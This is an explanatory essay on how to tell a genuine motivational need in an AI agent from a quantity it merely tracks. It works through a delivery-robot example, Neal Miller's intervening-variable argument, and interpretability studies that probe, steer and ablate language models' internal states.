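# How to tell a motivational need from a tracked quantity in an AI agent

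## What separates a quantity an agent tracks from one it needs?

In the psychology of motivation, a need is a lack of something an organism requires, such as food, water or warmth, and this lack affects its behaviour. *Grounding Context in Embodied Cognitive Robotics* describes how hunger makes foraging more attractive to an animal and unrelated activities, such as play, less attractive. Artificial agents depend on limited resources too: a robot has a battery, a trading program has a cash balance, and a language model can process only so much text at one time. Many of them keep an accurate record of how much they have left. But a record alone is not a need, just as a car's fuel gauge can show an empty tank without causing the car to seek petrol.

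The case is harder with an agent, because an agent does act on what it registers. A robot that drives to a charger may be somewhat like a hungry animal, or it may be carrying out a sensible step in the job its designers gave it. The two can look the same from outside.

### Basic terms

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) defines an agent as a machine that acts over multiple steps, with each later input depending on the outcomes of its earlier actions. Some agents are language models with software tools, which can run code or search the web and read the results. Others learn by trial and error without any text. Both kinds have a policy, which maps what the agent observes and remembers to what it does, usually by giving each possible action a probability. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions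 with GRAPE* (2025) explains that a language model is itself the policy, and its actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. A reward is a number that scores what the agent did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The assigned objective is the task or reward the agent has in the current situation.

An episode is one run of an agent from start to reset. For a language model, that is usually one session. The session has to fit in the context window, which is the text the model can read at one time, measured in tokens. A new session clears the context but does not change the weights, which are the numbers the network learned in training.

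Activations are the values a network computes while it processes an input. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a variable off the activations. A linear probe for battery charge would be ĉ = w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations at some layer and ĉ is the estimated charge. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, h′ = h + αv, to see how behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends steering as a causal check on what a probe has found. Ablation removes a direction or a component to see whether behaviour depended on it.

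In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used both probes and steering on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They derived a direction for each of 171 emotion words from stories the model had written. Readings along the "blissful" direction correlated at 0.71 with how strongly the model preferred an activity over others. Adding that direction to the activations for an activity raised its preference score by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players.

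### Three grades

Suppose a neural network controls a robot. The battery level can play one of three roles in that network, each with stricter requirements than the last.

At the lowest grade, a probe can recover the quantity's level from the agent's activations. This doesn't show that the level affects behavior, since later stages of the computation may never use it. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) contains a clear example. Its network learned to predict reward in a simulated task where time in a treasure zone earns more reward after charging up. The charge level showed up in the network's hidden states, the activations that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. But the network only predicted reward and chose no actions, so it cannot have needed charge. Agents that do act can show a similar gap.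 In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) gave agents small artificial tasks with a hidden state and found that an agent can encode the state and still control poorly.

At the middle grade, the agent uses the charge level as information for its assigned objective. It takes a shorter route or stops to charge when the delivery would otherwise fail. Ordinary training should often produce this behavior. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts and Bolland (2022) trained recurrent networks on tasks that reveal only part of the situation. During training, the hidden states became more correlated with the variables that mattered for good control and lost information about irrelevant ones. So a competent agent will probably track charge well wherever it matters to the job, and accurate tracking is not evidence of a need.

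From here on, "need state" refers only to the highest grade, an internal state that is set by a deficit and that changes what the agent pursues even where the deficit has no bearing on its assigned objective. A variable that is merely readable, or that serves only as information for the objective, is a tracked quantity. Some of the literature uses "need" more loosely, for the deficit alone.

Interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside networks, already has a formal test for whether a network uses a variable. In *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), a classifier f with input O uses a variable M if forcing M to one value instead of another changes the distribution of outputs:

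P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)) for some m₁ and m₂.

A need state and a merely useful battery reading both affect an agent's choices, so showing that a variable has effects is not enough to tell them apart. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the general point by distinguishing causal relevance from causal role. They advise researchers to state what operation a component performs, and then to predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone.

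### A delivery robot

A delivery robot has 20% charge, and the rest of its route uses 5%. A technician swaps the battery at the depot, so leftover charge doesn't help the delivery. Stopping at a charger slightly off the route adds three minutes. If the robot only tracks its charge, it drives on, but if it needs charge, it makes the detour even though the delivery doesn't benefit.

The example depends on the charge being irrelevant, which is easy to get wrong. Let p be the chance that the battery fails before the depot and L the delay in minutes if it does. A robot that only tracks charge should detour when pL > 3. Suppose L is 120. If p is 1%, the expected delay is 1.2 minutes and the robot should drive on. If p is 5%, the expected delay is 6 minutes and good planning is enough to explain the detour. An experimenter therefore has to bring p close to zero, both in fact and in the robot's estimate,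 before a detour counts as evidence of anything else.

A need would add a term n that grows with the deficit and remains even when p is zero, so the robot would detour when pL + n > 3. A robot that drives on may therefore still have a need. If p is zero and n is two minutes, the robot passes this charger but would stop at one that took only one minute.

Interventions inside the network must also account for how much charge the route requires. Lowering the internal charge level from 20% to 4% should send either robot to the charger, since 4% does not cover the route. Lowering it from 90% to 20% is more informative because the delivery is safe at both levels, so a robot that only tracks charge should keep to its route.

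Even a clean detour proves little on its own, because it could be a habit. Suppose the robot trained on long routes, where passing a charger with less than 25% charge often ended in a flat battery and a lost reward. Training would have favoured stopping at any charger below that level, and the robot would still do so on a short route, where stopping has no benefit. Schulz and Scheuber recommend using an identical copy of the machine as the baseline for any state that an experimenter induces in it, and repeating the runs because policies choose partly at random. A copy that starts at 90% would show whether low charge caused the detour, but not whether it did so through a general state or through a single learned link between the gauge reading and turning toward a charger. A robot with only that link would not also prefer jobs near chargers, or give up part of a delivery fee for a charge, unless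 training had taught it those reactions too.

### The deficit and the push to act

Psychologists have long distinguished a lack from the motivation to correct it. Clark Hull based a theory of learning on this distinction in 1943, and a framework called homeostatic reinforcement learning later expressed it mathematically. In this framework, an agent has internal variables with set points, the levels at which the need is zero, and it learns to act in ways that keep the variables near them. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) defines a need as the deviation from the set point, and a drive as the process that links the need to the motivation for appropriate behaviour. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) measures the drive as the distance from the set point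 and counts a reduction in it as reward.

If the delivery robot's set point is a 100% charge, then at 20% it has a deficit of 80 points, whatever it does next. The drive is whatever makes the robot weigh that deficit against three minutes of delivery time. A robot that only tracks its charge has the deficit but not the drive. A need state, in the working sense, requires both a deficit and a drive.

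Need and motivation can also diverge in brains. *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reports recordings from two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus of hungry mice. It models need as the food deficit that the animal predicts, and motivation as need accumulating over time, once food is accessible, until it crosses a threshold and the animal acts. When a mouse set off to look for food, activity fell in AgRP neurons and rose in neurons with receptors for the hormone leptin. When the experimenters made the food inaccessible, AgRP activity rose and activity in the leptin-receptor neurons stayed level. The need model fitted the AgRP neurons better, and the motivation model fitted the leptin-receptor neurons better. Each comparison rests on only four to six mice per group and on the models being the right ones to compare,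 but the inaccessible food is a useful case because need increased without an increase in the push to act.

Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, argues that a deficit does little by itself. Rats do not generally eat more when they return to a place where they have been hungry. But a cue that came with food while they were hungry can make them eat even after the hunger has gone. On Berridge's account, hunger mainly amplifies the value of food and of cues for food. If needs in artificial agents worked similarly, then on a road with no charger, a robot with low charge that needs to recharge might behave exactly like one that only tracks its charge. An experiment would have to put a charger within reach to tell them apart.

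### Four tests

A single detour could come from a need state, a habit, or a cautious plan, so telling them apart takes several kinds of evidence. Each test below gives a different result for a need state than for a charge level that the robot merely tracks.

1. A need state changes action in unrelated contexts, where the deficit has no bearing on the assigned objective. A tracked charge level would leave those choices as they were.
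2. A need state subsides when the agent makes good the deficit, and its effects on behaviour reverse. With a tracked level, recharging would update the reading and any plan that depended on it, and there would be no other effect to reverse.
3. A need state competes with other objectives, so that the agent gives up some of what it would otherwise achieve in order to reduce the deficit. A robot that merely tracks charge would spend time at the charger only when that saved the delivery more than it cost.
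4. A need state persists over episodes for as long as the deficit lasts. A tracked level might carry over as a number in memory, but it would have no influence in the new episode unless the new task gave it a use.

These tests examine how a state affects action and leave open whether the state feels like anything. Research on people already separates the two. Berridge describes an experiment in which thirsty participants saw happy or neutral faces too briefly to notice them. After happy faces, they poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise relies only on behaviour, including what models report and which of two tasks they choose, and assumes nothing about inner experience.

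Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, do not require conscious feeling for an emotion, but they still reject Anthropic's description of Claude's states as functional emotions. They argue that the emotion directions shift what the model writes, as any other feature of the context would, without changing its motivational state. The preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues does not rule out that reading. The researchers added the "blissful" direction only at the words that named particular activities and left the competing activities alone. This changed how the model represented some of the options, rather than putting the model into a state and then observing what it chose.

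## Why suppose a hidden need rather than many separate reactions?

Researchers infer a need state from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly, and the inference can easily become circular. Schultheiss and Wirth (2018), in *Biopsychological Aspects of Motivation*, give the example of explaining a man's shouting at Mary by his aggressive disposition, when the evidence for the disposition is that he shouts. Likewise, if the only evidence that a delivery robot needs charge is that it makes detours to chargers, the need cannot explain the detours.

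A sceptic could list the robot's reactions without supposing a need. When the gauge is low, the robot turns toward chargers and refuses long jobs, and perhaps training taught it each reaction separately.

Avoiding this circularity requires evidence other than the behaviour itself. Schultheiss and Wirth point to research on testosterone, which seems to make animals more likely to assert their dominance when a rival challenges them. Researchers can inject the hormone, or remove the glands that make it, and see whether behaviour changes. For thirst, a blood test can provide independent evidence. Animals drink when their osmolality, the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood, rises. In *Hydration level is an internal variable for computing motivation*, Minamimoto, Yamada and colleagues (2012) studied osmolality as a possible basis for the value that monkeys place on water.

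A voltmeter would provide similar evidence of a robot's low charge, but it would not show whether a single state connects low charge to the robot's various reactions. In the 1950s, the psychologist Neal Miller worked out what would count as evidence for such a state.

### Nine links or six

Coons (2014), in *Neal E. Miller*, describes Miller as above all an experimentalist, and Miller's argument starts from what an experimenter can do and measure. Psychologists already defined drives in this way. *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* lists the steps: the experimenter deprives the animal for a set number of hours, measures behaviours that vary with the length of deprivation, and then lets it eat or drink its fill. In this scheme, drive is an intervening variable, a quantity that a theorist places between observable causes and effects.

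Miller's example was thirst. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, feeding it dry food or injecting it with a strong salt solution. The experimenter can then measure how much the rat drinks, how fast it presses a lever for water, or how much bitter quinine the water must contain before the rat stops drinking. If each treatment affects each measure separately, a full account needs 3 × 3 = 9 causal links. If all three treatments produce one state, and that state affects all three measures, the account needs only 3 + 3 = 6. In general, n treatments and m measures need n × m links without the state and n + m with it. Two treatments and two measures need four links either way, but with ten of each the state reduces the count from 100 to 20.

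The convenience of a shorter list of links doesn't make the state real. The stronger argument is that a single state restricts what the experiments can find. Suppose a day without water and a certain dose of salt lead rats to drink the same amount. If drinking depends only on thirst, and always increases with it, the two treatments must have produced equal thirst. They should therefore also produce equal lever pressing and equal tolerance of quinine, whereas nine separate links would allow any combination of results.

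The restriction is easiest to see when the effects are proportional. If treatment i raises thirst by aᵢ, and each unit of thirst raises measure j by bⱼ, then the effect of the treatment on that measure is

eᵢⱼ = aᵢ × bⱼ.

The ratio between two treatments' effects, a₁/a₂, is then the same for every measure. If salt adds 10 ml to a rat's drinking and dry food adds 5 ml, and salt also adds 40 lever presses, dry food should add 20. Supposing a single state is justified only if the measures rise and fall together. *Black box inference* (1998) proposes an empirical procedure for comparing a model that includes an intervening variable with one that doesn't, and applies it to two questions, one of which is whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

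Simplicity can favour either side, as the debate about chimpanzees shows. *Snipping or Editing?* recounts that defenders of chimpanzee mindreading say one ability explains many behaviours that would otherwise each need their own rule. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk reply that a mindreading chimpanzee would need rules about behaviour anyway, so mindreading is an addition to them. A sceptic about the robot could similarly argue that it must have a learned link between its circumstances and each of its actions, whether or not it also has a need. Simplicity doesn't settle this, because training doesn't necessarily produce the network with the shortest description. If training rewarded nine reactions separately, the network may contain nine separate links.

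An experimenter could run Miller's test on the robot by lowering its charge in several ways, such as sending it on a long drive or swapping in a half-empty battery, and then measuring how many minutes it will spend on a detour and how much of its delivery fee it will give up for a charge. Even perfect agreement between these measures would not establish a need, because a robot that merely tracks its charge also has a single variable, its estimate of the charge, linking the treatments to the behaviour. If it uses that estimate in all its planning, its reactions will rise and fall together too. Agreement is evidence against a set of unrelated reactions, but it is evidence for a need only where charge is irrelevant to the assigned objective.

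### When the measures disagree

In Miller's own work on hunger, different measures gave conflicting results. Rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus ate more than normal rats when food was freely available, which suggested that the damage had made them hungrier. But they also worked less hard to get food, and less quinine was needed to put them off it, which suggested that they were less hungry.

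Around 1960, the British zoologist Robert Hinde used such disagreements to criticise the concept of drives more generally. Psychologists and students of animal behaviour often assumed one drive for each broad function, such as feeding or reproduction. Hinde argued that each function has several partly independent causes, and that giving them a single name makes them seem more unified than they may be. People may then be less inclined to look for the separate causes. Hinde also objected to treating drives as a kind of energy that builds up until behaviour releases it.

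Some disagreements come more from how researchers measure the state than from the state itself. How much an animal drinks, for instance, depends on more than its lack of water. According to *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms*, small animals drink with their meals and in anticipation of thirst, and they can learn to drink in response to a signal that has repeatedly accompanied thirst. In people, a pleasant or unpleasant taste can override the body's regulation of fluids. So two rats that drink different amounts may be equally thirsty, and a careful experimenter would try to remove these influences before rejecting the idea of a single state.

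If the disagreement remains, it may be better to conclude that there are several states than that there are none. Thirst is a good candidate, since an animal can need water because its blood is too concentrated or because it has too little fluid outside its cells. Both conditions make it drink, but the second also leaves it short of salt. An experimenter who offered both plain and salty water could therefore find two patterns of drinking, while one who measured only the total amount drunk would see one.

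Adding states reduces the saving, though. If k states each connect to all n treatments and all m measures, there are k(n + m) links. With three treatments and three measures, two states need 12 links, more than the nine direct links they were supposed to replace. With ten treatments and ten measures, two states need 40 links, still far fewer than the 100 direct ones. A researcher who adds a state after a failed prediction therefore needs to run a wider range of experiments or give a reason to think that each state has only a few of the possible links. Otherwise the theory can fit any result and is no different from a list of reactions.

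### From drives to incentives

Psychologists also changed their view of what the hidden state does. They once thought of drives as unpleasant states and of reward as relief from them. Berridge describes how theories based on incentives, the attractive properties of things like food and drink, largely replaced this view.

Some of the evidence against it came from experiments that fed animals without letting them taste the food. Berridge reports that in some studies, rats that could send nutrients straight into their stomachs by pressing a bar did not press it at all. They did learn to press it when each infusion came with a taste of saccharin, but not for the taste alone. In other studies, rats worked for stomach feeding but earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats walked slowly to a place where they expected milk in their stomachs, but ran to a place where they could drink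 it. Dogs that received their daily calories through a vein kept eating ordinary food.

Clark Hull's theory treated drive as a general source of energy. Roughly, the tendency to perform an action was its habit strength H multiplied by the drive D, so a strong drive would boost even habits unrelated to the deficit. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Summary* explains why this failed. Hunger and thirst favour the kinds of behaviour that evolution has fitted to them, rather than energising activity at random. They also influence learned actions only if the animal has had a chance to learn what the reward is worth in that state.

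An incentive theory can express this by making the value of an action a depend on its possible outcomes o and on the deficit d:

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × v(o, d).

Here P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to outcome o, and v(o, d) is the value of o when the deficit is d. The model still has a hidden state, but that state now changes the value of particular outcomes instead of pushing every action.

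Two measures can disagree even when a common state underlies both, because the agent may not have learned the value of what one of them offers. A hungry rat may not press a lever for a new food if it has never eaten that food while hungry, even though it eats eagerly from a bowl. A robot might likewise ignore a charger it has never used when its battery was low. Before concluding that there is no common state, an experimenter should check that the agent has had a chance to learn the value of what each measure offers. A state whose effects depend on learning could still affect many decisions, but not necessarily from the start.

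### Naming a need and explaining it

A state that predicts behaviour well may still explain little. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, make this criticism of broad human motives such as the need for competence. Psychologists have used that need to explain why monkeys solve puzzles, why people spend years learning a skill, and why both explore without obvious reward.

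Murayama and Jach object that psychologists use such a motive to explain behaviour without explaining the motive itself. It is a black box that supposedly generates action, and anyone who asks how it does so may only be given another generator. Murayama and Jach do not think the problem is circularity, and they accept that such a motive can unify many behaviours and even predict new ones.

The lack of a mechanism also makes the motive hard to define. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves maths exam results. Self-esteem might be a separate influence, in which case the researcher should hold it constant. But if it is part of the need, holding it constant would remove part of what the researcher wants to study. Statistical tests can show that two questionnaires measure different things without showing how the underlying concepts differ.

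Murayama and Jach propose studying the computations that produce behaviour. In their view, a motive emerges from these underlying processes and is not the original cause of behaviour. People come up with the motive to make sense of regularities in what they do and feel. Murayama and Jach illustrate the idea with a robot that takes in sensory information, combines it with stored information and selects an action.

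Murayama and Jach's conclusion may go too far, because a state can consist of smaller processes and still cause things. The pressure of a gas consists of molecular collisions, yet it can burst a balloon. Miller's version of thirst also avoids much of the criticism because it specifies both the causes of thirst and its effects. Murayama and Jach themselves note that early drive theorists treated motivation as an intervening variable with external causes. The criticism applies more strongly to something like a chatbot's "need for approval" if nobody can say what the chatbot lacks or what would increase the lack.

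Researchers also have less reason not to look inside an artificial agent. If a robot seems to need charge, they can look for a part of its network that uses the charge deficit to increase the value of charging. They might find that part, or they might find a separate adjustment for each action. The need would then be a hypothesis about a computation, and it could be wrong even if it predicted the robot's behaviour fairly well.

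### Do the measures agree in language models?

In March 2026, *Motivation in Large Language Models* reported several measures that can serve as a rough version of Miller's test. The study used five models, all considerably older than the leading models of late 2026: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The 1,305 tasks ranged from writing code and stories to counting to a billion.

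The models rated their motivation for each task from 1 to 100. In separate sessions, they did the tasks or chose between two of them. In the choice experiment, the prompt asked the model to choose a task and do it, but the researchers stopped the model once it had announced its choice. GPT-4o graded all the answers from 1 to 7 on seven criteria, including apparent effort, and the average of all seven was the overall performance score.

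The measures agreed to some extent when no one tried to change the models' motivation. When a model consistently chose one task over another, it had rated the chosen task about 12 points higher on average. Ratings made before a task correlated at 0.31 with effort, 0.33 with performance and 0.18 with the length of the answer. The 0.33 correlation means the ratings account for about 11% of the variation in performance. The researchers note that this is comparable to what psychologists find in people.

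However, these correlations are across different tasks, so they could arise without a common motivational state. The tasks included physical actions that a language model cannot perform and requests that it ought to refuse. A model might rate such tasks low because it classifies them as unsuitable, and also answer them poorly. Task type alone accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings. Comparing the same tasks under different treatments is therefore more informative.

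The researchers did this by putting one of ten short messages before each task. Eight were meant to raise motivation, including an offer of $1,000, a threat of punishment, encouragement and an appeal to guilt. Two were meant to lower it by presenting the task as meaningless or the effort as futile. Only three messages suited the choice experiment, where the researchers attached them to one of the two tasks. The averages over the five models were as follows.

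| Message | Reported motivation (1–100) | Chose the task with the message | Effort (1–7) | Performance (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 50.0% | 5.56 | 5.41 |
| Money | 82.4 | 81.1% | 5.42 | 5.22 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 62.1% | 4.96 | 4.87 |
| Futility | 68.1 | 12.5% | 5.38 | 5.16 |

A single state that raised all four measures could not produce this pattern. The models reported more motivation when threatened with punishment than when offered money, but the offer influenced their choices more. The threat also reduced effort more than the futility message did, even though the models reported far more motivation under the threat and chose the threatened task about five times as often as the futile one.

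The disagreement also appears within individual models. GPT-4o's reported motivation rose from 82 to 96 under the threat, yet it chose the threatened task only 43% of the time. With the futility message, its reported motivation rose slightly, to 86, but it chose the task only 25% of the time. Effort fell under the threat in all five models, with the largest fall in Llama, from 5.49 to 3.81.

All eight messages meant to raise motivation raised the average rating before the task, but none produced a statistically reliable increase in average effort, and seven reduced average performance. The researchers caution against averaging because the models reacted differently. Encouragement, for example, raised GPT-4o's effort from 5.83 to 5.97. The two discouraging messages had more consistent effects and lowered ratings, effort and performance on average.

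*Motivation in Large Language Models* concludes that motivation is a coherent construct that organises the models' behaviour. That seems too strong. The measures agree moderately across tasks and fairly well when the researchers discourage the models, but they disagree when the researchers try to motivate them. A defender could suppose that threats also produce a second state, such as caution, which shortens answers while raising reported motivation. The average answer did shrink from 541 tokens to 411 under the threat. But a defender would need separate evidence of caution, for instance that other treatments expected to produce it also shorten answers and raise reported motivation.

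Better agreement would still not have shown what caused the effects, because every treatment was text. The futility message included the words "there is no point in trying hard", which is close to an instruction to do less. A model could follow that instruction, or write as a discouraged person would, without any change in its motivational state. Miller's treatments were more varied. Withholding water and injecting salt act on a rat's body in different ways, so it is informative if they have the same effects on behaviour. For all ten messages about motivation, an obvious alternative explanation of the effects is that the model understands what the messages mean.

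The messages also created no deficit. The models were not short of money before the offer, and nobody paid them $1,000 afterwards, so the experiment could not show whether supplying what was missing would reverse the effects. A closer equivalent of Miller's test would reduce something the agent uses, in several ways that don't all depend on telling it about the shortage, and check whether its choices and effort change together.

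## What does it show to find the quantity inside a network?

Neal Miller could only infer thirst from a rat's behavior, but researchers can look inside an artificial network. With the delivery robot, they would usually start with a probe for its charge. They would then steer along the probe's direction to see whether the robot turns toward a charger, and ablate the direction to see whether it stops doing so. Finally, they would check whether the direction affects only that action or many kinds, such as which jobs the robot accepts and how fast it drives. Each result rules out some explanations, but a robot that merely tracks its charge could produce all four, just as it could pass Miller's test.

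### What a probe can read

A probe can succeed even if the rest of the network doesn't use the variable, because the information may have come straight from the input. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the language model gpt-oss-20b in a small text maze with a key and a locked door. Before the model began to reason about its move, a probe identified whether the model was carrying the key with 100% accuracy, even in situations outside the probe's training data. But this information was in the prompt, so the perfect score is not surprising.

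Camera images can supply the information too. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied networks that control robot arms using camera images and written instructions. They trained probes to estimate how promising the arm's situation was, with a target that stayed at zero throughout a failed attempt and rose toward one as a successful attempt neared its end. R², the share of the variation that a probe accounts for, was 0.74 for a policy called Pi0.5. It was nearly as high for DINOv2 (0.69) and CLIP (0.67), which process images but don't control robots. A baseline of random projections reached 0.56, which suggests that much of the signal did not depend on what the policy had learned.

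A probe may also pick up a different variable that is correlated with the intended one. Suppose the robot always starts at 100% and loses one point of charge per minute. After 40 minutes it has 60%, and a probe that reads only elapsed time will predict its charge perfectly. Starting some runs at 70% separates the two variables. After 40 minutes, the robot has 30% left in those runs, but the probe's estimate is still 60%.

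Simulated foraging tasks make this mistake easy. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability* (2026), the agents receive both their energy level and the fraction of the episode that has passed, so a network could encode either one. Internal quantities can also depend on each other. In the game Crafter, an agent loses health when it runs out of food, water or energy (*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, 2026). A probe for food might therefore partly measure health.

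Zhang and colleagues controlled for elapsed time by comparing only moments from the same task and time step. The probe on Pi0.5 still gave the more promising moment the higher score in about 92% of pairs, compared with about half when the researchers shuffled the labels. They also used the probe to help select among 16 candidate actions, and the success rate at pushing a plate rose from 26.7% to 44.3%. However, a separate program made the selection, using a simulator to try out each candidate, so the result shows that the information is useful but not that the policy uses it.

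A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because researchers may have looked for the wrong variable. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report doing this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks. Their early probes targeted quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of text position and line width.

### A count that a model uses but does not need

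Much of the text that language models learn from has a fixed line width, so predicting it well includes predicting where the lines break. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens and has to keep count of the characters. In one example, a line holds up to 50 characters and already has 42, which leaves eight. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. In general, if the line width is W, the count so far is n and the next word needs s characters, the line should break when

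s > W − n.

Gurnee and colleagues found representations of all these quantities in the model. A linear probe for the character count had an R² of 0.985. Even so, the count does not lie along a single direction. As it grows, the activations follow a curve through six dimensions, which keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable without requiring ever larger activations. Steering along the probe's direction could therefore push the activations off the curve, to a point that matches no count at all. The researchers instead took out the average activation for the true count and put in the average for another count c:

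h′ = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

This changed whether the model predicted a line break before "aluminum". Ablating the dimensions that carry the count made predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, with no comparable effect elsewhere. Such an ablation can mislead if the network stores something else in the same dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues considered that less likely here because the count is active almost everywhere in the text.

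So the model represents the count and uses it, and the space on a line runs out, as a battery does. But these results can be explained without attributing a need to the model. The count helps the model predict text, which its original training rewarded, and ablating it mainly harms the one prediction it is useful for. A model that needed room on the line might write "tin" instead of "aluminum" when space was short, even though the sentence was about aluminum. Gurnee and colleagues did not look for such behaviour, so their experiments cannot rule it out, but they also give no reason to expect it.

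### Producing a choice and normally causing it

A direction for preference seems closer to a motive than a count of characters does. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for such a direction in two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between many pairs of tasks and used the choices to score 6,000 tasks, so that the model tended to choose the higher-scoring task in a pair. They then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations at the end of each task's text. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

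The researchers steered Gemma's choice between two tasks by adding the probe's direction to the activations at one task's tokens and subtracting it at the other's. The largest change was 6% of the activation vector's typical length. Across this range, the probability that Gemma chose the steered task went from about 0.01 to about 0.99. Random directions at the same strength had no effect.

But when the researchers removed the direction altogether, Gemma's choices hardly changed. For a direction v of length one, this ablation is

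h′ = h − (v · h)v.

When Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98–99% of pairs, even at the layer where steering had worked best. Removing random directions changed more choices, leaving between about 75% and 96% the same.

Steering shows that a direction can produce a choice, but not that it normally does. If Gemma's choices normally depended on this one direction, removing it should have left the model with little basis for choosing.

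Gilg and colleagues suggest that the choice depends on many directions, and that the others are enough when one is removed. They did find others. After they removed the first direction, a new probe trained on what remained predicted scores for familiar kinds of task almost as well, though not for new topics. They also mention that one direction out of 5,376 dimensions may be too small a part of the network's activity to matter. That fits poorly with the larger effect of removing random directions, which is itself puzzling because a random direction should have little to do with preference. The ablations may reflect how easily the network is disturbed more than they reflect its preferences.

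In another experiment, Gilg and colleagues ran the same pair of tasks in reverse order and copied the activations from the end of that prompt into the original run. This flipped Gemma's choice in 57% of cases. The result is better evidence of what normally drives the choice than results from artificial directions, because the model produced the copied activations itself. But part of what the activations carried was which position to choose, whatever task was there. In a follow-up, copying them flipped the choice about 84% of the time when both runs had the same tasks, and still did so about 31% of the time when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks.

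Qwen's probe was slightly more accurate than Gemma's at the layers where the researchers steered, yet steering moved the probability of a choice by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Much stronger steering did not help. This was a small pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and Qwen's design may also have contributed to the weak effect, since it sends each token through only some of its components.

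The probe's direction may also have been the wrong one to steer along. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three smaller models. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for reading the concept differed from the best direction for changing it.

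For example, suppose a₁ is the robot's charge plus its temperature, and a₂ is its temperature alone. The best probe for charge is a₁ − a₂, which cancels out the temperature. But a real change in charge affects only a₁. Steering along the probe's direction raises a₁ and lowers a₂, as if charge had risen and temperature had fallen, and the rest of the network may respond to both changes. Sadeghi and Becker found that steering worked better along directions closer to the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

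A failure to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the variable. The same caution applies to the maze experiment, where Okcu and colleagues had only limited success changing the model's moves by editing its activations. Transplanting reasoning text from another decision did redirect the moves. The model may not have used what the probes found, or the edits may have missed the part it used.

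### Is an estimate of success a gauge or a motive?

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward an agent can expect from then on, usually with later rewards counting for less. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for something similar in the language model Qwen3-8B, an internal estimate of whether the model's current approach will succeed.

They built the axis from 300 simulated games. In each game, a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, which let the researchers decide when the player would discover the rule. They then examined Qwen's activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. The axis is the average activation after the point where the paragraph satisfies the rule, minus the average before it:

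v = mean(h after) − mean(h before),

averaged over the games.

Elapsed time could be a confound here too, because the words after the dash come later in the paragraph and the axis might partly represent position. The axis also separated the two parts of a paragraph well for 25 new rules, but position could explain that result too. Other results are harder to explain by position. Readings were generally higher for correct code than for versions with bugs or shuffled lines. When the researchers asked whether an answer to a competition maths problem was correct, the reading was higher on "yes" than on "no", and the pattern reversed when they asked whether it was incorrect.

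Jiang and colleagues steered Qwen by adding the axis to all its tokens, rather than only to those describing one option. Steering toward high value made Qwen more likely to say that a partial solution would turn out correct. The model was also less likely to backtrack, which the researchers detected from phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", and it wrote shorter code with fewer comments. Steering toward low value made it backtrack and explore other approaches more, and write long, rambling comments in its code.

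All these effects make sense if the axis is a gauge. An agent that expects its approach to fail has good reason to try another one, whatever it is working on. The estimate would be a motive if the model acted to raise it for its own sake, for instance by switching to an easier problem than the one the user set.

The evidence on choices suggests that the quantity is a gauge. When Jiang and colleagues raised the value of an option in the user's message, Qwen did not pick it more often. Gilg and colleagues did change choices by steering the options, but they used a different model, so the difference in results may not be due to the directions alone. Jiang and colleagues also trained 50 versions of Qwen to pick a particular word from a list. That word had the highest reading among the options in 21% of trials before training and 36% afterwards. The training therefore affected the reading, but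 another word still had the highest reading in most trials, which would be odd if the reading determined the model's choice.

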